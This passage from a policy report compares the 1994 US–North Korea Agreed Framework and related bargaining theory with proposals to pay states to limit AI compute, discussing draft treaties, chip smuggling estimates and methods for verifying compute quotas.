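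If both sides can foresee this later deal, it can weaken an early one. An early deal also relies on the stronger state being willing to punish cheating and eventually go to war. But if the weaker state cheats and reaches the second stage, both sides would prefer a new deal to a war. A government that expects this has less to fear from cheating and may get a better offer by doing it. Bas and Coe suggest that some states might therefore pursue nuclear weapons mainly in the hope of a more generous "bribe". A payer that deals with several such states has a reason to resist, since giving in to one would encourage the rest.

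Bas and Coe extended the argument in *Give peace a (second) chance* (2018). They predicted that governments would make deals either early, when a programme is rudimentary, or late, when it seems close to success, but not in between. The payer backs early deals only with sanctions and late ones with the threat of immediate conflict, but the late deals still have to be more generous. A state that expects a late offer will refuse the early one and keep building.

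Bas and Coe compared these predictions with the history of deals over nuclear programmes and found support for them. This evidence is useful but limited, because few states have ever had such programmes. In an earlier chapter, they also warned that luck explains much of what happened in these programmes, such as when they made breakthroughs and when spies found out. The record is fairly good evidence of when governments made deals and what they paid, but weaker evidence of why a government turned an offer down.

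North Korea only partly fits the predictions. The Soviet promise of reactors in 1985 was an early deal, and the Agreed Framework was more generous. But North Korea had accepted the Soviet offer, and it began bargaining with Washington only after the Soviet Union had failed to deliver the reactors.

Volpe says leverage falls as a programme advances, while Bas and Coe say the price rises. These claims conflict less than they seem to, because Volpe counts what the state has to give up as well as what it receives. The second stage in the 2012 model also begins roughly when a state can make bomb material, which is when Volpe thinks its bargaining position is strongest. On both accounts, a government that wanted the highest return would get a reprocessing plant or centrifuge hall working before it sold any restraint.

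### Paying every year not to build

Spaniel (2019), in *The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements*, is more hopeful about payment. His model also has a state that could build nuclear weapons and a rival that would be worse off if it did. The state does not build if the rival can credibly threaten preventive war or if the weapons cost too much. Otherwise, the rival offers concessions and the state accepts them, both immediately.

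These deals work because they let both sides avoid the waste of building weapons. Suppose two states divide benefits worth 100 a year. The weaker one gets 20 without nuclear weapons and would get 40 with them, but it would spend the equivalent of 8 a year on the weapons. It gains from any deal that gives it more than 32, and its rival gains from any deal that gives the weaker state less than 40. They might settle on 36. If the rival then stopped paying, the weaker state would build the weapons, and each state would get 4 less a year than under the deal.

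The payments have to be steady. The rival pays each year for another year without weapons, so a state that takes the money and then builds weapons loses the next payment and has to pay for the weapons. A single payment at the start would give it less reason to hold back.

In Spaniel's model, cheaper weapons make a state's threat stronger, but very cheap weapons leave its rival no reason to offer concessions, as Duck of Minerva's *Explaining Butter for Bombs Agreements* (2012), a post on a political science blog, points out. In the example above, if building cost nothing, the weaker state would demand at least 40, and its rival would save nothing by paying. A state that wants steady payments therefore needs weapons that it can afford but that are expensive enough that it would rather not buy them.

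If Spaniel is right, the state gains nothing from waiting, because its rival offers a fair deal at once. Bas and Coe reach a different answer partly because the state in their model can make progress in secret. According to the blog post, Spaniel's basic model leaves out secret work, a serious omission for North Korea. In a later talk, *Bargaining Over the Bomb* (Spaniel 2016), he added uncertainty and found that the rival's best offer might then be too low to stop every programme. He also found that a deal can fail if the state expects to lose its ability to build, because the rival would then have no reason to keep paying.

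His model starts with a state that could already build a bomb. Steady payments can persuade such a state to leave that capability unused, but because they reward the capability alone, they may give another state a reason to acquire it.

### What North Korea tried to sell

North Korea probably did not build its first reactor to sell a freeze. The reactor started up in 1986, so it must already have been under construction when Moscow made its offer in 1985, and North Korea did not offer to trade the programme to the United States until 1993. But once the Americans had agreed to pay for the plutonium freeze, North Korea had good reason to find out what else they would pay for.

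One chance came in 1998, when the United States grew suspicious of an underground site at Kumchang-ri, about 40 kilometres north-west of Yongbyon. North Korea said the site was for national security, not nuclear work. Congress would release $35 million for that year's oil only if the president certified that North Korea was doing no nuclear work outside the agreement, so the Clinton administration needed to see inside the tunnel to keep the agreement going.

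North Korea reportedly asked for $300 million to let Americans inspect the suspect site, nearly three times what the United States had paid KEDO by the end of 1998. It also wanted a million tons of food, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., N. Korea Reach Agreement On Suspect Site Inspection*. American officials replied that they would not pay for access and that food aid depended on humanitarian need. On 16 March 1999, North Korea agreed to a first visit in May and to later ones. In return, the United States promised a project to help North Korea grow more potatoes, with a food-for-work programme.

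The United States was also sending food separately. It announced 100,000 tons six days after the agreement and another 400,000 tons on 17 May, the day before the inspection began. This brought the year's total to 600,000 tons, compared with 500,000 in 1998. Some press reports described a confidential document that promised 500,000 tons in exchange for access. The timing makes it hard to believe that the food and the access were entirely unrelated. But North Korea had a famine and had received nearly as much food the year before, so the United States might have sent most of the aid anyway.

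Fourteen American scientists and weapons specialists spent a week at the site and found "an extensive, empty tunnel complex", in the words of the State Department, quoted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Says N. Korea Site Nuclear Free; Perry Visits Pyongyang*. Sceptics suspected that North Korea had moved equipment out, because satellite pictures showed extra vehicles and people there before the visit. The State Department replied that construction was not far enough along for any such equipment to have been installed.

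North Korea asked for $300 million to let the Americans inspect a tunnel that turned out to be empty. It could make this demand without a working reactor because the Americans needed to know what was underground and could not tell. Nobody has shown that North Korea dug the tunnel to get paid, and it never got the cash. Even so, a government that wanted payment could learn from the episode that a suspicious building might be enough to get it.

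Benson and Wen (2012) give a theoretical reason not to overstate this. They compared a model in which a state can arm secretly with one in which outsiders can verify what it is doing. Secrecy did not increase the state's power to extort, because a state under inspection can still demand money by threatening to build openly. However, their result concerns what a state can extract overall, and North Korea was selling only access to one site. It could charge for that access only because inspectors had no right to go there.

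North Korea also asked to be paid for restraint on missiles. In August 1998 it fired a three-stage missile over Japan, and the Clinton administration wanted limits on its development, testing and export of missiles. According to press reports, North Korea asked for $3 billion over three years to end its missile sales, about 15 times as much per year as the United States was then paying KEDO. Washington refused, and talks in Pyongyang at the end of March 1999 ended with agreement only to hold more talks.

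The missile demand is weak evidence that North Korea built missiles in order to be paid for restraint, because it already had foreign customers for them. It could say that it was asking for compensation for lost business, much as the oil was officially compensation for lost electricity. But it could ask for more by claiming more lost sales, and nobody outside could check the figure. The two demands in 1999 suggest that North Korea had learned to charge for restraint, but they don't show that it had built anything for that purpose.

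### Factories that made more waste gas

The clearest measured case of producing a harm in order to be paid to stop it comes from climate policy. Factories that make HCFC-22, a refrigerant also used to make plastics, produce a small amount of HFC-23 as a by-product. A tonne of HFC-23 warms the planet more than 10,000 times as much as a tonne of carbon dioxide. Under the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, some factories could earn carbon credits by destroying their HFC-23. They sold the credits to buyers who needed to meet emissions limits.

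Destroying the gas cost far less than the credits were worth, so a factory could profit by producing extra waste gas and then destroying it. To prevent this, the scheme for developing countries admitted only factories with several years of past production and tied their credits to that output. Russian factories came under a different scheme with weaker oversight.

In a 2015 paper in *Nature Climate Change*, Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss examined the Russian projects, which destroyed HFC-23 or SF6, another powerful greenhouse gas. All of the projects raised their production of waste gas to unprecedented levels once they could earn credits for destroying the extra gas.

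This is better evidence of motive than anything in the North Korean case, because the same factories changed their behaviour when the rules changed. But it comes from a handful of companies that could increase their waste quickly and cheaply and earned credits automatically for every tonne. A government has to spend years building a reactor and then persuade a suspicious rival to pay for restraint. The Russian factories are most relevant to an agreement that pays a fixed rate for each unit of capacity, because a government could work out what an extra unit would earn before building it.

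### What a fixed baseline changes

Suppose a government hears that other states may soon pay it to limit its AI compute. One more unit of capacity costs 10 to build. If the agreement counts the unit, the government will leave it idle and receive 3 a year for five years. The payments total 15, so the government gains 5 by building a unit just to be paid not to use it.

The payers can remove this gain by choosing a baseline from before the talks began. The new unit then earns nothing, and the government loses the 10 it spent. But the government may think the payers will later give way and count the unit. If it puts the chance of this at q, it expects to earn 15q, so it gains from building only if q is above two-thirds (15q > 10).

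A two-thirds chance is a lot to expect, though a government has some reason to hope, because the 1994 payers compensated North Korea for two reactors it had not finished. The government must also expect the payments to last. If the agreement broke down after three years, even a unit that counted from the start would have earned only 9, less than it cost.

The calculation changes if the unit is useful. Data centres do ordinary work for hospitals, banks and researchers, and a government can use a new one until the limit takes effect. The table adds the value of that early use:

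| Value of early use | Result if the unit counts | Result if it does not | Chance of a revised baseline needed to make building worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gain of 5 | Loss of 10 | Above 67 per cent |
| 4 | Gain of 9 | Loss of 6 | Above 40 per cent |
| 8 | Gain of 13 | Loss of 2 | Above 13 per cent |
| 12 | Gain of 17 | Gain of 2 | None |

When the capacity is useful to the government, even a small hope of a revised baseline can persuade it to build. In the last row, the government would build without any agreement, though it would still welcome the payment. An outsider would see the same new data centre in every case. Even the government's own officials might not know whether they would have built it without the prospect of payment, because one ministry may want the computing and another the money.

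The purpose of the Yongbyon plants was easier to judge, since they had little obvious use apart from making plutonium. Japan's reactors were a harder case because they served a real power industry and also helped Prime Minister Sato bargain for Okinawa's return.

With a fixed baseline date, the payers can refuse to pay for anything a state built later, without having to work out why it was built. They would still need reliable records of what existed on that date and a way to resist pressure to move the date.

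### Why so few states copied North Korea

The small number of nuclear powers suggests that paying North Korea did not teach other governments to build up threats. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be as many as 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s, but there are only nine today. Spaniel (2019) writes in *Do Nuclear Agreements Work?* that more than five times as many states could have developed nuclear weapons as have done so, and he thinks agreements explain the difference. On this view, payment has prevented far more proliferation than it has encouraged.

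*The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* explains the small number differently. It argues that the threat of American sanctions stops most states from starting a weapons programme, because they depend on the United States for trade or protection. Since the late 1970s only isolated governments have tried, and sanctions hurt them least. The argument rests partly on a statistical study of countries between 1950 and 2000, which covers only the first years after the Agreed Framework.

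North Korea had unusually little to lose. A country with a large export trade could lose much more each year if it provoked sanctions than KEDO spent on North Korea. North Korea's oil also came late and its reactors were left unfinished, which gave other states little encouragement to sell a freeze.

Some governments may have copied the method without going as far. Volpe reports that Saudi Arabia promised in 2015 to match Iran's enrichment capacity, hoping to get a defence treaty and weapons from Washington. Libya traded its centrifuges for sanctions relief in 2003. But Italy, Japan and Pakistan had all used their nuclear programmes to bargain with the United States before 1994, so later governments could have learned the method without North Korea's example.

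The lack of imitators is good evidence that one payment did not start a rush to build reactors, but weaker evidence about payments for other kinds of restraint. Governments that copied North Korea would have risked sanctions, isolation and perhaps a military attack, for equipment that was of little use to most of them. Far more governments could try the same tactic where building carries no such penalty and the equipment earns back its cost.

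## Has anyone proposed paying states to limit AI compute, and how alike are the two cases?

Nobody appears to have proposed paying a state cash to keep its AI compute below a quota. Proposals for AI treaties usually offer governments access to chips or AI systems for joining, and many also rely on denying those things to states that stay out. None of the proposals appears to discuss the Agreed Framework, so the comparison here rests on the facts of the two cases, without a published study to draw on. The 1994 deal is fairly similar to paying a smaller state to limit its compute, but much less similar to a bargain between the United States and China.

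### A draft treaty with one cap for all

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, in which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues set out a full treaty. The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task, until researchers know how to do so safely, which could take decades. The United States and China would lead the coalition and would at first be the only members of its Executive Council, where each could veto any decision.

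The draft's main limit is on the size of a training run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a chip performs. Every member would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a quarter of what was used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre. Smaller runs would need no permission.

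Each state would also have 120 days to bring any cluster of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s into facilities that inspectors could monitor. The H100 is a widely used Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners would keep their chips and could go on running existing AI systems, so a member could hold a lot of compute as long as it did no large training runs. The clause in the draft closest to a compute quota lets the Executive Council limit how many AI chips members make each year.

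In return, Scher and colleagues suggest benefits such as "security and access to AI infrastructure for allowed use". They also imagine an earlier stage in which countries pool resources, so that a government could benefit from AI without paying for its own programme. They do not say how much anyone would contribute or receive.

The benefit the draft treaty states most clearly is permission to buy, own and make AI chips under supervision. Members would normally refuse to sell chips to outsiders. A state that tried to build superintelligence despite the treaty could face sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes. Scher and colleagues describe the freedom to hold chips without provoking such a response as a positive incentive to join. A government that already owned chips might reasonably see this as a threat, since the treaty would offer it something it already had.

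The draft does include compensation for chip owners. A government might buy their chips, subsidise their electricity if they moved the chips to a monitored site, or pay a reduced price for broken chips so that it could certify their destruction. The US Constitution would require the government to pay for any chips it seized. All these payments would go from a government to people and companies, mostly in its own country.

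One of the precedents in the draft is closer to a side payment. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, grew out of an American programme to secure Soviet weapons, and it kept former Soviet nuclear researchers employed in peaceful work. Like the Agreed Framework of the same year, it tried to buy nuclear restraint, but it paid scientists who might otherwise have sold their skills. Scher and colleagues cite it because their treaty would put some AI researchers out of work.

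They also mention North Korea, which left the NPT and kept building weapons despite sanctions. They would make leaving an AI agreement harder by requiring a state to give a year's notice and to hand over or disable its large chip clusters before it left.

The United States and China would pay the treaty's running costs. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier design published on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would instead have every member pay on a scale based on UN contributions. Richer members could also give money voluntarily to help others use safe AI. A smaller state would therefore have to pay dues as well as accept the limit, and any help it got would depend on other governments' goodwill, as KEDO's oil fund did.

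### Other inducements

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed proposals made since 2023 and found three main ways to attract members. One is a joint laboratory that would pool members' money and talent. Another is to share AI technology and resources with states that are not at the forefront of development. The third is for an international body to certify states that meet its safety standards, and for certified states to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. Scholefield and colleagues think this would give other states a powerful reason to sign if the United States and China both adopted such a rule.

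Most of the cost of trade restrictions falls on the state outside the trade bloc, whereas KEDO's members had to pay for the oil shipments each year. That makes restrictions attractive to a government whose parliament dislikes paying other states for restraint. Restrictions also avoid rewarding a state for having built up a threat, because every certified state gets the same access.

Scholefield and colleagues take the idea of sharing technology partly from *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025). Benefit sharing means efforts to spread AI's economic and social gains to more countries. The paper describes three forms, in which leading states or companies could share resources such as computing power and data, give access to finished AI systems, or hand over part of the profits. The profits could reach other countries as cash transfers,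 shares in AI companies or a global development fund.

Dennis and colleagues also point out that leading states could make these benefits depend on following safety rules. Giving cash on that condition would come close to paying for restraint, though a safety rule need not limit how much compute a state held. Much of the interest in benefit sharing comes from people who want poorer countries to have more AI, and a compute quota would usually leave those countries with less. Paying states in computing power would give them more of what the quota was meant to limit.

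Access to AI systems may not be worth much as a payment either. Dennis and colleagues note that people in most countries could already use ChatGPT, Claude and similar systems, and that the market may spread AI's benefits without any special effort. A payer would have to offer something companies did not already sell, or first cut off access to what they did sell. Politics would also affect who received access. Wiaterek and Snoeij argue in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (2025) that rivalry between the United States and China strongly influences how AI's benefits spread. An ally with little compute might therefore get more than an unfriendly state whose restraint mattered more.

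Incentives are still one of the less developed parts of this literature. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) examines how control of compute could support four possible systems of AI governance, and raises the open question of how governments could encourage others to take part.

Governments had agreed on much less when these proposals appeared. In 2024 the United States and China reached an understanding that restricts AI control over nuclear weapons. UN members had also agreed to hold a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which Dennis and colleagues suggested as a place to discuss benefit sharing. Neither agreement offered payment for limiting compute. Scher and colleagues judged in mid-2025 that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough about superintelligence to accept a halt.

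### Three possible sellers of restraint

The 1994 Agreed Framework is a warning that a state may accept payment for limiting a capability while secretly pursuing it by another route. How far this warning applies to AI compute depends on which state is paid. A rival power, such as China in a deal with the United States, would have very different strengths and motives from a smaller state with a few large data centres.

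| | North Korea, 1994 | Rival power | Smaller state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth and need | Poor, isolated, short of energy | Rich, with its own AI industry | Probably well off, and dependent on trade |
| Strength beside the payer | Far weaker, and hostile | Similar, and hostile | Far weaker, but often friendly |
| Limit on the payer | None on American weapons | Probably the same limit | Perhaps the same limit, but with little say over it |
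| Ordinary use of what it gives up | Almost none | Very valuable | Valuable, though it could rent some from abroad |
| Pace of change | Slow | Fast | Fast, and it must import its chips |

### Money buys less from a rich state

North Korea was poor and short of energy, and the freeze cost KEDO's members only about $200 million a year. Few governments with a worrying amount of compute would be that poor. At the 2025 price, 100,000 H100s would cost about $3.1 billion, which is more than 15 years of KEDO's spending, ignoring inflation. A government that can afford those chips is unlikely to give them up for energy aid on KEDO's scale.

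The warning is stronger for a rival power such as China. North Korea badly needed the payments, yet they did not stop it from buying centrifuges, and no sum that Congress would approve could matter as much to China. A deal would have to offer something China cannot buy, such as security or a limit on American AI.

The Agreed Framework is a weaker warning about paying a smaller state such as the United Arab Emirates, which would risk much of its trade, foreign investment and chip supply if others caught it cheating. North Korea had little to lose, although the payment mattered more to it than it would to the Emirates. The risk of losing trade and investment deters cheating only if the country's trading partners are willing to punish it, and carrying out that punishment is harder than promising it.

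### Strength and trust

North Korea may have enriched uranium partly as insurance, because it was too weak to hold Washington to its promises. China would have less need for such insurance, since it could respond openly to a broken US promise by building more data centres or restricting trade. But it would have a stronger reason to cheat for advantage. A hidden AI programme might let China overtake the United States, its main rival, while a few bombs could never have made North Korea the equal of the United States. Washington would face the same temptation. Scher and colleagues expect that if states could choose which chips to declare, the US and Chinese governments would each assume the other was hiding some, and that this suspicion could cause the agreement to collapse.

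Paying a state of similar strength also creates a problem that did not arise in 1994. Heavy fuel oil could do little to change the balance of power between North Korea and the United States, but money, energy or advanced AI given to China could help it compete with the country that was paying. Overall, the warning from 1994 is therefore stronger when the state being paid is a rival of similar strength.

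A smaller state would often be a friend of the payer. Besides the United States and China, Dennis and colleagues name France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates as places where companies are pursuing the most advanced AI, and none is an enemy of the United States. The closest nuclear precedent for such a country is Japan, which kept its promise not to build a bomb. The Agreed Framework's warning is therefore considerably weaker for friendly states, though it would apply almost in full to an isolated and hostile one.

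Even a friendly state might want a reserve, though. Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful governments could use shared benefits to pressure weaker ones. A country that gave up its own data centres in return for AI run from abroad would have to worry that the supplier might switch it off during an unrelated dispute.

### Whether the payer accepts a limit too

The Agreed Framework did not require the United States to give up any warheads, whereas MIRI's draft would put the same training cap on American and Chinese companies. Each country would get the other's restraint in return for its own, so the two might not need a side payment.

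The treaties that Scher and colleagues cite as precedents for numerical limits restricted all their parties. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States and other naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships. The START treaty of 1991 led the United States and the Soviet Union to retire more than 4,000 warheads each. If one side cheated, the other could stop complying and build again, a more useful response than cutting off oil shipments to North Korea.

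In a deal with a rival power, a limit that binds both sides would weaken the warning more than any other difference from the Agreed Framework. A mutual cap between the United States and China would resemble START more than the 1994 deal, and KEDO's failures would have little relevance to it.

A country paid to limit its compute while the payer kept developing AI would fall further behind every year, and might eventually be too weak to insist on payment. North Korea did not have this problem, because America's nuclear arsenal did not grow more threatening to it with each year of the freeze. A deal that limited only the payee's compute would therefore be worse for the payee than the Agreed Framework was for North Korea, and harder to keep.

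A smaller state would benefit less from a shared limit. The training cap would be the same for everyone, but the United States and China would appoint the inspectors who approve larger runs, and only they could amend the treaty. No member could import the machines that make AI chips unless both agreed. A country without an AI industry would give up the chance to build one under rules that two others controlled. These terms are still fairer than those of 1994, so the Agreed Framework is a weaker warning here, but only slightly.

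### What the state gives up

Freezing the plutonium plants had almost no effect on ordinary life in North Korea. Scher and colleagues accept that their proposed halt would be more disruptive, delaying useful AI systems and imposing costs on industry and financial markets.

The cost to a state depends heavily on what the agreement limits. Under a cap on training runs, a hospital could still use an existing AI system to read scans, and the data centre would still earn money. A quota on the total number of chips would cost the state much more, because every chip it gave up could have earned income. The payer would have to cover that lost income before the state gained anything from the deal.

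This strengthens the warning for both kinds of state. A deal would cost more, and even a government with no military plans could profit from breaking the limit. North Korea had to hide its centrifuges for years before they could be of any use, but a hidden data centre could start earning money or running government services at once.

The effect would be weaker for a smaller state, because it could rent computing power from data centres abroad. Unlike North Korea's replacement reactors, rented compute could be available within days. China would probably not accept American data centres as a substitute for its own.

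### A limit that loses its value

A fixed limit on compute would weaken over time, unlike the plutonium freeze. A kilogram of plutonium was about as useful to a bomb-maker in 2002 as in 1994, but according to Scher and colleagues, better methods have cut the computation needed to train an AI system to a given level by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, after about 15 months, a training run at their 10²⁴ cap could do what had originally taken four times as much computation. If the cap stayed the same for eight years, as long as the plutonium freeze lasted, such a run could do what had originally taken about 6,500 times as much.

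Progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of normal progress. For this reason, their draft restricts research into better training methods as well as the size of training runs. A quota on chips alone would not stop that research, so a state could obey the quota and still develop more capable AI.

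The payer could then either pay the same amount for less restraint each year or ask for a lower quota. Each request would give the payee a chance to raise its price. Scholefield and colleagues report one proposal for member states to review their compute threshold at least once a year, and another to revise thresholds as often as every couple of months. The United States and its partners took almost 14 months after signing the Agreed Framework to conclude a single contract for the reactors. The need for such frequent changes strengthens the warning for both kinds of state, because each change gives the parties another chance to disagree.

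AI chips are typically useful for only a few years, according to Scher and colleagues, and most countries have to import them. If suppliers stopped selling to a smaller state that broke its quota, its existing chips would gradually become outdated, which would also work in the payer's favour. A halt in foreign sales would weaken China much less, because it is developing its own chip industry.

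## Would a paid compute quota invite hidden capacity?

Any compute quota, paid or not, gives a state a reason to hide capacity. Payment also gives the state something to lose if it is caught, which discourages hiding if the state trusts the payer and thinks discovery is reasonably likely. Inspectors could probably count the chips a state declares, but nobody has shown that they could reliably find the ones it leaves out.

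In North Korea, inspectors missed uranium enrichment because it used none of the plants they were watching. A state could similarly get more AI capability than a compute quota was meant to allow without exceeding the number of chips counted. It could keep undeclared chips, use chips in another country, or develop algorithms that get more out of its permitted chips.

### Undeclared chips

The best evidence on hidden chips comes from smuggling. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, estimates in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that China had still received smuggled chips equivalent to about 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, roughly a third of its total AI computing power. The estimate's 90 per cent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

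Its researchers began with court cases and press investigations, which contain allegations about nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Prosecutors have yet to prove most of these. The researchers then guessed that between 10 and 80 per cent of smuggling comes to light, with 25 per cent as the middle value, based partly on estimates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. This method gave about 530,000. A separate calculation, based on how many dealers sell smuggled chips in China and how much each sells, gave about 700,000. The two results are close enough to make the rough scale believable, but each depends on quantities that nobody has measured.

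Two cases make up almost nine-tenths of the alleged total. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged a senior vice president of Super Micro Computer, a Californian server maker, and two other men with conspiring to smuggle servers to China. A company in South-East Asia had ordered $2.5 billion of servers, of which at least $510 million worth allegedly went on to China. Associated Press' *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026) reports the FBI's claim that the men fabricated documents and set up fake equipment to pass inventory checks. In the second case, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI allowed for the possibility that none of the missing 50,000 had reached China.

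Customs records also don't match. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, traced diverted chips through six months of government records and concluded that its findings "almost certainly understate the true volume".

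These discoveries tend to come late. On 1 October 2026 US authorities arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a Californian server business, over more than $300 million of servers that had allegedly gone to China through Malaysia and Singapore. *5G CATS* (2026) notes that investigators in such cases have pieced the route together from shipping and payment records months or years later. A state that hid chips under a quota could still lose its remaining payments once caught, but it would already have used the chips.

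Smuggling is an imperfect guide to cheating on a quota. China never agreed to the American export limits, and selling restricted chips is legal there, whereas a state under a quota would have accepted some inspection. But a government would be harder to catch than a smuggler, because it controls its own customs service. The figures mainly show how many chips can go missing when outsiders check only the sale. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the American controls depend on knowing where chips go after the sale but provide no way to find out.

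### How inspectors would look for them

Inspectors could search for secret data centres or account for every chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends relying mainly on the chips. A hidden data centre may be hard to spot, and engineers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites. Chips come from very few factories. MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, notes that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors in AI chips, and that two or three companies dominate the special memory they need. China's own chip industry is still a small gap in this system. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

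A worldwide count of AI chips could be 97 per cent complete and still miss all the smuggled ones, since Epoch AI's estimate of them equals only about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Factory records would help most with new chips. Older chips have already passed through dealers and cloud companies, and inspectors would have to establish who held them when the quota began. The IAEA had a similar problem with the plutonium North Korea had separated before 1994, and never solved it.

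Scher and Thiergart describe several ways to check chips once inspectors know about them:

| Method | What it could show | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Visits and cameras at declared sites | How many chips are there, and whether any leave | Permission to enter; the technology exists |
| Chips that report their location | Roughly where each chip is | Better protection against tampering by a state |
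| Work logs, with some jobs run again as a check | Whether the chips did what their owner said | A data centre that both sides trust |
| Power use and other outside measurements | Whether the chips are probably training a large system | A method that still works when the owner is trying to mislead |
| Limits on data links between groups of chips | That the chips can serve users but not join a large training run | Small changes to existing equipment, and access to it |
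| A secure processor attached to each chip | What the chip is doing, without exposing secrets | Nearly two years of design and testing for one version |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Many kinds of violation | Staff who are willing and able to speak |

Most of these methods would need years of research before anyone could use them. MIRI's *Summary* of the report, published in March 2026, lists the same main obstacles as the 2024 original. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful in *Verification for International AI Governance*. Even under pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics, they found that governments could verify rules for data centres within a few years with a serious effort. Governments would need to install special hardware in data centres and build one centre that all sides had verified.

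Experts disagree most about the hardware. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports estimates that range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". In *Part III* of a series on secure chip attachments, Aarne and Petrie (2025) warn that existing commercial designs would often not be secure enough for rival states. They would add factory inspections and a chip register, and have intelligence agencies look for violations.

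They also suggest testing one in every thousand finished devices. If someone had tampered with 1,000 devices, the sample would have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one of them. With 100 tampered devices, the chance is under 10 per cent. This sampling is therefore better at catching large-scale cheating, which is also what a quota most needs to prevent.

Data from outside the chips could show inspectors where to look. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari studied 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties. They propose continuous monitoring of power grids, chip exports and cloud services, with unusual data automatically triggering a visit. They want the trigger to be automatic because governments have often been unwilling to demand an inspection of a country with a powerful friend. That could matter for a quota,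 since many of the states that might accept payment are friends of the United States. Their data cover what the treaties allowed inspectors to do, but not how often inspectors caught cheating.

Better monitoring can also make an agreement harder to reach. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) explains that records of chip use could reveal how a laboratory works or which sites do military research. A state that fears spying will restrict access, which makes others less sure that it is complying, so they ask for more access. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a full nuclear test ban, and the United States wanted seven. They settled for a treaty that did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspectors.

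Monitors would therefore be fairly likely to detect a large new data centre with chips from the main suppliers and power from a public grid. They would be much less likely to find chips that had disappeared before the first count, particularly if the owner spread them over many small sites.

### Chips in another country

A state can use more compute than it holds by renting the rest. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, reports that China's Tencent agreed in December 2025 to pay $1.2 billion to use 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips from a Japanese cloud company. Epoch AI's figures imply that a B200 has the computing power of about 2.5 H100s, so the contract covers roughly 37,500 H100-equivalents. That is about an eighth of the total in all public smuggling allegations, and the deal was legal under American law. Customers in China have reserved much of South-East Asia's new computing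 capacity for five to seven years.

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a rough estimate from 2026, puts the amount available to rent at about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold between 2022 and 2025.

Whether rented chips count as hidden capacity depends on the wording of the quota. If it covered only chips inside a state's borders, the state could rent as many as it liked abroad without breaking the rules or concealing anything, and inspectors would not count them. If the quota covered all the compute a state used, unreported rentals would be a violation.

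Rentals leave more evidence than hidden chips do, because the cloud company has a contract and records of payment and use. The UN's Scientific Advisory Board describes a system in which developers would notify a government or international body before training a highly capable AI system, and the cloud company would check that notice before supplying the computing power. The board considers this technically feasible. Scher and colleagues suggest that treaty members could also refuse to rent chips to states outside the treaty.

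Detection could be quite reliable if the host country and the cloud company both took part, but it would be weak if the host stayed outside the agreement or the company did not know who its real customer was. Renting would also undermine systems that check only a chip's location, because someone in another country can use a rented chip while it stays where its owner declared it.

### Better algorithms

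If better algorithms keep cutting the computation needed by two-thirds a year, a state that gave up half its chips could make up the loss in under eight months. That rate reflects research around the world. One country working alone would probably be slower, though it could use whatever researchers elsewhere had published.

Chip tracking and inspections would reveal nothing here, because the number of chips would not change. Outsiders could read the country's published research, listen to whistleblowers, or test its finished AI systems. Tests would give the most direct evidence, but a state could withhold its best system, and MIRI notes that AI capabilities are still advancing faster than evaluators' ability to measure them.

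Daley treats this as a different problem from finding a secret data centre, because a training run within the limit could still produce the capability the limit was meant to prevent. He adds that developers can improve some systems without any new training, by letting them use more compute on each question. A quota on all compute would at least restrict that, but a cap on training runs would not.

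Detection is least certain when hidden capacity comes from better algorithms, and this may not even be a violation, because an ordinary quota on chips would not forbid them. Payment is also unlikely to be the reason a state improves its algorithms. Any state would like to get more from its chips, and a limit on their number makes this more valuable whether or not the state is paid to accept it.

### Less time to respond

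Finding a secret programme helps only if the other side still has time to act. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, modelled how that time changes during a pause in AI development.

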